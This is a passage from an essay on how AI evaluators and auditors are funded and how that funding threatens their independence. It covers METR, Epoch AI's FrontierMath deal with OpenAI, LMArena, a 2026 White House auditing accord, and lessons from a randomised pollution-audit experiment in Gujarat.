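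| LMArena | Venture capital and sales | Fees for evaluations | $250 million raised by January 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and private testing | Fees for private testing | – |
| UK AISI | Taxes | Access | £100 million to start in 2023 |
| The US institute | Taxes | Access | Up to $10 million in 2024 |

METR's donors include several large foundations, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. It also gets money from UK AISI and a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR now refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees. In 2025 it was still open to employees' donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. An employee who owns shares in a developer could lose money if METR published a damaging report, so the stricter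 rule removes a conflict of interest.

The free tokens are harder to give up. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. At $10 per million tokens, a project that used 20 billion tokens would cost $200,000. METR could in principle raise that from donors and pay the normal price, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model that way.

METR's costs also depend on the companies it studies. It recruits from the same small group of researchers, so when those companies pay more, METR has to raise more money to keep its staff. Hardware review sites had the same problem when Intel and AMD started hiring their editors.

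Epoch AI publishes much more about its income. Its *Funders* lists a $22.7 million donation from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The donations listed with amounts total about $50 million since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million, or 96%. The donor's share of Epoch AI's total income must be lower, because the list leaves out donations under $70,000 and gives no amounts for contracts. Still, Epoch AI would be in serious trouble if Coefficient Giving stopped giving.

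Coefficient Giving also has a personal connection to Anthropic, whose models Epoch AI ranks. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, according to the Substack essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Nobody has shown that the connection changed a score, and outsiders can rerun many of Epoch AI's tests. But a hardware reviewer whose main advertiser had similar ties to Intel would be expected to disclose them.

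Donors can also disappear for reasons unrelated to evaluation. The same essay estimates that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 ended about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. Some groups are better protected because they have several large donors. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces new funding for an AI safety research nonprofit.

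### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI also does paid work for the companies it ranks. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as partners, and its work for OpenAI caused the most trouble.

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. The funding became public on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had worked under strict secrecy agreements, and many hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI later said that its contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership sooner, and that it should have negotiated harder.

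OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems was a bigger issue than its funding of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI, which had the record score, could see all the questions and solutions except for a held-out set of 50.

OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train on the problems. In *bruce's shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic asked why Epoch AI hadn't insisted on something stronger, and whether the held-out set had existed when Epoch AI first described it as a safeguard. Epoch AI's later comparisons couldn't show whether access had helped OpenAI.

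In Epoch AI's defence, it approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI, and hundreds of very hard mathematics problems are expensive to produce. Without OpenAI's funding, the benchmark might have been much smaller or might not have existed. Futuremark relied on membership fees from chip makers for similar reasons. But a secret funder with the answer key is worse than a known member with a developer's version of the software, because readers don't know to be suspicious.

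Epoch AI has since promised to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. It says it seeks full editorial independence over anything publishable, and it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients. OpenAI is still a client. In 2026, OpenAI was Epoch AI's partner for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for a tool to check answers to a newer set of unsolved problems. Epoch AI also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a small stake in the industry's success.

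### Evaluators that sell their services

LMArena began as a university research project and became a company in 2025. Investors put in $100 million that May and another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Since September 2025 it has sold evaluations to developers and other businesses, using the same crowd of voters as its public leaderboard.

This gives LMArena plenty of money, but it also means a developer can be both a customer and a contestant. LMArena has a good reason to keep the ranking honest, since its business would be worth much less if people stopped trusting it. But a favour to a big customer brings in money this year, while the damage to LMArena's reputation may come years later or not at all.

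Artificial Analysis, which compares models' quality, speed and price, sells research subscriptions to businesses choosing models and private benchmarking to AI companies. Its founders say that nobody can pay for a place in its public rankings. They also say they test some services through accounts that don't identify them, so that providers can't give them better service than usual. This is like a hardware reviewer buying a graphics card from a shop, but it costs far less. Readers still can't see how much of the company's income comes from the developers it ranks.

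### Taxpayers

Government institutes don't need to sell anything to developers, but a change of government or priorities can affect them quickly, as the changes to the US institute's name and duties show. The US institute also started with far less money than the British one.

A government can pay for an evaluation without running it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to get one developed, and proposes nine criteria for choosing a developer: a government agency can do it alone, work with contractors or give grants to outside organisations, or the AI company can do it. One advantage of grants, as with UK AISI's support for METR, is that the evaluator can have other funders too. If a new British government cut that support, METR would still have money from American foundations.

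### Auditors that the developer hires

The White House chose a different arrangement in its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks the accord calls for. The company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

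In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model ..." by 31 December, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The word "hire" means that the company selects and pays the auditor, unless it volunteers for something stricter. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so they will be choosing auditors a month before the standards are due. Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the auditors' reports.

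Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, and strict rules on qualifications would probably help it against less established competitors, but the complaint is correct. Under the accord, a developer could hire a firm to audit controls it had helped design, or limit the audit to the controls that work best.

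Suppose a developer interviews three auditors, and each independently has a 30% chance of being lenient. The chance that at least one is lenient is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The developer can end up with a lenient auditor without bribing anyone, just by picking the firm whose proposal it likes best, much as developers could once test many versions of a model on LMArena and publish the best result.

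The auditors would also have very few customers. A specialist firm that audits three of the six signatories loses perhaps a third of its income if one of them leaves after a harsh report. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can more easily risk losing one, although even a big firm can go easy on a lucrative client. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

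Illinois's SB 315 is stronger than the accord because it is a law, but it too leaves the choice of auditor to the developer.

Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to make such audits more trustworthy. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. A nonprofit body with government-approved standards would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The American accounting profession has had a similar body, the PCAOB, since the Enron scandal.

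They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, where the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and looks at the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any important deception by the company.

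These levels would fix one problem with the accord, since level 1 and level 2 audits would no longer both count simply as "an audit". They wouldn't fix the payment problem, because a level 2 auditor sees more and so could withhold more findings. Brundage and colleagues therefore say there is an urgent need to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies.

### What happened when somebody else paid the auditor

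The best experiment on this question was on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit audits and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately.

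Duflo and colleagues found that under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors therefore wrongly reported at least 52% of plants as within the limit. Their readings tended to fall just below it, as you'd expect if they had decided on the result before measuring.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution follows a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The improvement was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters, where it presumably did the most good.

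The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the plants received all the changes together. Assigning auditors at random may have had the largest effect, or auditors may have become honest mainly because someone might repeat their measurements. The difference matters for AI evaluation because some of these changes would be much easier to copy there than others.

The repeat checks look the easiest. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same version of the model. If the first evaluator had falsified ten results, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that the second would rerun at least one of them. This only works for things that can be measured twice, such as a chimney's emissions. It wouldn't work for judging whether a company takes its safety team seriously, because no instrument measures that.

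Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had plenty of plants, and its auditors could all do roughly the same job. If only three firms are qualified to audit a frontier developer, a random draw still gives the developer its favourite a third of the time. The developer would also have to let a firm it hadn't chosen see its most valuable secrets, so somebody would have to vet all the firms beforehand.

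Gujarat's plants also had a regulator that could punish them, so honest reports gave a plant over the limit a reason to cut its pollution. The signatories of the White House accord face no legal penalty if an auditor finds their controls inadequate. Honest audits would still inform the board, but they seem less likely to change the signatories' behaviour than they were to change the plants'.

Finally, there is no evidence that AI evaluators falsify results the way Gujarat's auditors did, so there may be less dishonesty to remove. Pressure is more likely to make them agree to leave some things untested. Repeating their measurements wouldn't reveal those omissions, but no longer letting developers choose their auditors might help.

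3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the researchers promoted their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. A similar trial in AI would be difficult with six companies, but it could randomise individual audits rather than companies. For each new model, a draw could decide whether the developer or a central body picked the auditor. Collecting enough audits to compare the two arrangements would take years.

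### A fund that picks the auditor

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a central fund for AI assessment, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. Leading developers would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Capital spending at the top companies ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion when the plan was written, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere.

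Though small for the developers, the sums are enormous for the evaluators. If six companies each paid $30 million, the fund would have $180 million, about eight times Epoch AI's largest grant. The contributions would also grow automatically as the companies spent more on AI.

Koivula and Tlaie take their model from Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and its successors still inspect cars and medical devices. So inspection paid for by industry can last. But AI developers may have less reason than brewers to want a strict inspector. A brewer whose boiler explodes loses the brewery, while a developer whose AI model helps somebody make a weapon may bear only a small part of the damage.

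A pooled fund protects the assessor from pressure by any single company, but not by all of them together. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the initial funding. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can stop paying, as NVIDIA did when it left Futuremark's membership programme. With six equal contributors, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, and that risk could influence its managers' choice of the next assessor. A legal duty to contribute would largely solve this problem, though the companies could still lobby to change the law.

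### Would anybody pay to read an AI evaluation?

Businesses choosing an AI model have the same reason to pay for comparisons as people choosing a laptop, and they have more money. If 2,000 companies each paid $10,000 a year, an evaluator would receive $20 million a year, nearly as much as Epoch AI's October grant. The results would be as easy to copy as a graphics card chart, but the evaluator could also sell tests that are little use to anyone but the buyer, such as one on a bank's own documents.

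Customers can also make sellers pay for evaluation. Desai describes a new joint offering for companies that sell AI agents. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls in areas such as data security, with a certification called AIUC-1, which includes quarterly technical tests of the agents. Because the seller pays, it again has an incentive to find a lenient auditor. That incentive is weaker if customers know enough to reject a bad certificate, as a large bank might but most people who use a chatbot wouldn't.

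Tests for dangerous abilities have no such customers. Suppose a test prevents enough harm to be worth $1 to each of 300 million people, or $300 million in total. Nobody would buy a $50 subscription for a $1 benefit, especially one they would get anyway if others subscribed. The free-rider problem that hurt The Tech Report is much worse here, because people benefit from the test without reading about it.

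Tests of AI's effects on society have a similar problem. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* covers 248 outside sources and 186 reports that developers released with their models, on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. It finds that developers' reporting is sparse, often superficial, and declining in areas like environmental impact. A company choosing a chatbot for customer service doesn't pay for the water that cools the data centre, so it has little reason to pay somebody to measure how much is used.

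Insurers are a more promising source of money, because they lose money when a risk is bigger than they estimated. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to developers that pass a credible assessment. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurance covers, and to require audits when they buy AI themselves. Funding from insurers could work well for ordinary accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, but it would work badly for a catastrophe. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion and the disaster costs $1 trillion, the insurer bears 0.1% of the loss and will spend only as much on testing as that share justifies.

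That leaves taxpayers and compulsory contributions from developers to pay for most of the testing for catastrophic risks. Either could last longer than funding from a single donor, provided that the evaluator's budget doesn't come up for renewal just after it has published embarrassing findings. Setting the budget for five years at a time would help, and would also keep the funding in place through at least one American presidential election.
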